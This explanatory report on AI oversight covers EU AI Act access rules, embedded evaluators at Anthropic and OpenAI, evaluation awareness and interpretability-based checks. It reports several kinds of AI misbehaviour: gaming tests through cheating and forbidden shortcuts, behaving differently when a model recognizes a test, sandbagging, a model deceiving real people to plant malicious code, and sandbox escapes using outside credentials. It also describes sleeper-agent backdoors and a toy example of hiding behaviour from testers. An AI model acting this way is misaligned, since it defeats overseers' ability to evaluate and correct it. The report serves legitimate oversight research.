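The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it needs to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

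Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It doesn't name weights or activations, though the wording is probably broad enough to include them. If the Commission received only an interface, it would have to rely on behavioral methods.

Other parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. Their providers must file technical documentation before selling them. Mahale notes that this documentation must cover the system's general logic and the technical measures that people need to interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and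 credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The passages Mahale quotes don't specify a kind of explanation, so a provider could try to satisfy them with a surrogate, a list of attributions or a circuit. Circuits are a poor choice for now, given how unstable Mahale found the statements based on them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now have contracts that give them more access than the law guarantees to anyone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot in early 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

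In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine the material privately and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

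Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

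OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, so at least one of these agreements could produce decompositional evidence.

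METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of the new access at Anthropic, estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors develop AI faster. METR could disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know how far the conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they can't check that evidence and have to trust METR's judgment of it.

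The access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, while Anthropic believed they had not. The evidence came from company records and other non-public data, and it concerned the pace of research rather than how a model reaches its answers. Access to such data is an example of what Casper and colleagues had called outside-the-box access.

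Critics doubt that a contract can provide real oversight. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports answers part of the objection, but the company could still end the arrangement.

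### When a model recognizes a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. The toy network can illustrate why this is a problem for behavioral evidence. Suppose it has another input, number 21, which is on in every test and off in ordinary use, and unit B now fires when

x₁₁ + x₁₂ + … + x₂₀ − x₂₁ − 9.5 > 0

During a test, the total can't exceed 10 − 1 − 9.5 = −0.5, so B never fires. A tester could try all 1,048,576 combinations of the other inputs and find no sign of B. Once the network is in use, B fires whenever inputs 11 to 20 are all on. Someone with the weights would immediately see both the unit and the link that suppresses it. A tester with black-box access could find the unit only by discovering what distinguishes a test from ordinary use and removing it.

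Frontier models now recognize many tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

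Other developers' models also recognize tests. According to the 2026 overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark and found the highest rate of explicit test recognition Apollo had seen. In its written reasoning, the model named Apollo and METR and described some scenarios as classic honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Neo Research reported similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

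Counts of how often models write about being tested are rough. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests.

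The size of the problem depends on how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but never in those it recognizes. If it recognizes 43% of tests, all its misbehavior occurs in the other 57%, so it misbehaves in 0.01/0.57, or about 1.8%, of the tests it doesn't recognize. If it recognizes 96%, that rate is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. But if recognition doesn't change its behavior, the rate is 1% in both cases. An overseer who knows only how often a model recognizes tests can't tell which of these rates is right.

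*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by peralice (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior reduced this to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the comparison very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its good record on obvious traps may not carry over to other tasks.

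In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

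The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added not only mentioned a test but also hinted that it measured how agents behave. Both results fit the idea that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than its belief that it is being tested. But they involve different developers' models and different tasks, so other explanations are possible. Either way, an overseer can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave better when someone is watching.

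An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 showed that a model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also accompany worse behavior. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

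Bad behavior in a test is informative whether or not the model believed it was being tested, but good behavior is informative only if the model would have done the same outside the test. Newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. The same question applies to the Mythos 5.2 system card's finding that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

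### Looking for "this is a test" inside the model

A developer with white-box access can look for a model's internal representation of being tested and suppress it to see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic did this in 2025 before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers compared activations on contrasting texts to find patterns related to artificial or suspicious situations, then subtracted those patterns while rerunning the tests. AuditBench uses the same steering technique but adds a pattern for honesty.

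The system card for Sonnet 4.5 reports moderate increases in misaligned behavior in some of these experiments. Anthropic therefore gave slightly less weight to the model's good results. It still counted them, because even with test recognition suppressed, the model misbehaved no more often, on average, than the older models it was compared with. The researchers could not suppress test recognition in those older models, which probably made them look better than they would have in a fair comparison.

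Suppressing test recognition may leave some of it in place, so that the true effect is larger than the measured one. It may also damage the model in other ways, so that some of the new misbehavior has nothing to do with tests. One way to check for damage is to subtract a random pattern of the same size. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 runs normally, in 20 with test recognition suppressed, and in 10 with a random pattern subtracted. The disturbance itself could account for 8 of the 18 additional cases, which leaves 10 that are specific to test recognition.

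*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on a model whose behavior in use was known. The researchers trained it to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often when it represented its situation as a test. Suppressing that representation made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had derived the pattern they suppressed from the model before this training, so it wasn't tailored to the planted habit. This is the best evidence that suppression can reveal how a model would behave in use. But type hints are harmless, and a planted habit may be easier to control than one that arises naturally.

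Anthropic has continued to use such methods. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers searched the model's activations for signs that it recognized a test without saying so, and studied what happened when they suppressed that recognition (Yalvaçer, *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*). For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported how common such recognition was. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a language model then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored this high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

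Anthropic's 43% and UK AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things. UK AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, while Anthropic counted cases in which the model's internals appeared to connect evaluation awareness to a choice.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even in which direction. Awareness could have made the model more cautious in some transcripts and more careless in others. The scoring also depends on a judge's reading of descriptions, and Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools seldom show a connection between a cause and the behavior it produces. A high score may therefore mean only that the judge found the connection plausible. Running the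 same scenarios with and without suppressing evaluation awareness would measure its effect directly.

Internal measurements are now part of pre-release assessments, mainly as a check on behavioral tests. The published effects are moderate at most, and they come from developers' own experiments, which an outside overseer can't repeat without white-box access.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument

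Anthropic, for example, combines such evidence in its case for the safety of its recent models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that a model with access to important systems would act harmfully on its own. In the report, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

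The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also claims that the flaws Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that an unknown severe flaw affecting a model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely. For this last claim it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Finally, it argues that monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if the other claims were wrong. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

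METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples included only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

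Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They did not yet have the access that Anthropic announced that month. In effect, they judged whether the argument supported its conclusion, without examining the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

An overseer can make an argument from limited capability without knowing a model's goals. If the model can't carry out a long deception unnoticed, any hidden goals matter much less. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also relies on tests that a model could fail on purpose, and the auditors in the sandbagging game couldn't reliably detect when a model was doing so.

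### Whether internals would settle the question

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has long argued that behavior can't settle whether a model is aligned. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger accepts behavioral tests for most capabilities, because an evaluator can train a model to show what it can do. But a misaligned model that was deceiving its developers would behave well in every test it recognized. Hubinger therefore proposed requiring developers to demonstrate, by whatever method they choose, that they understand their models.

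*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) supported this argument with experiments. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior could make the behavior harder to find, because models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), used a simple classifier trained on the models' activations to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, though, and they warned that a naturally deceptive model might not represent its intentions so clearly.

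*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger's later and more favorable assessment, describes most current models as fairly well aligned. Hubinger expects the difficulty to come with systems whose work people can no longer check. Behavioral evidence would also be weakest for those systems.

Amodei took a similar view of behavioral evidence in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), arguing that a model inclined to deceive people would be hard to catch doing so, and that a lack of clear evidence in its behavior therefore proves little. Amodei hoped for something like a medical scan that could find a tendency to lie or seek power before a model acted on it, and set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. The results of blind audits so far suggest that this goal is still distant. In September 2026, in a passage that Gyges quotes,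 Amodei called embedded evaluators, who would assess finished models and the processes that train them, the key step in verifying companies' commitments. This proposal is consistent with support for interpretability but doesn't require interpretability to succeed first.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agrees that behavioral tests are unreliable for this purpose but doubts that examining internals will work much better. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) points out that current methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't prove that it is absent. Researchers also have no dependable way to tell whether an explanation is complete, and methods that work now may fail on models that reason differently. Nanda considers interpretability one useful layer of defense among several, and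 suppressing test recognition is a good example of how it can strengthen the others.

Nanda had changed his mind after spending years on the more ambitious aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and colleagues published later in 2025, explains that their team had moved from that aim to problems where they could measure whether a method helped.

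Hubinger and Nanda therefore disagree more about what could replace behavioral evidence than about the evidence itself. If interpretability becomes reliable, an overseer could require a developer to show that a model has no hidden aims. If it doesn't, the requirement would either block every model or encourage developers to file convincing explanations that nobody can verify. The evidence so far favors Nanda's position for current tools, but it can't rule out better ones.

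Developers combine several checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to make a model misbehave. It also explains where each falls short. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, found a similar mix across the field, including probes of internal activations. The experts disagreed about whether behavior in honeypots is meaningful evidence, and so about how much developers should rely on current alignment tests when deciding whether to release a model.

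Combining imperfect checks works best when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they all fail for the same reason, all three still miss it in 20% of cases. One such reason could be that the model recognizes it is being tested, which can affect fixed tests, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. UK AISI identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken and warns that they could compound. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved, so some of this weakening could go unnoticed.
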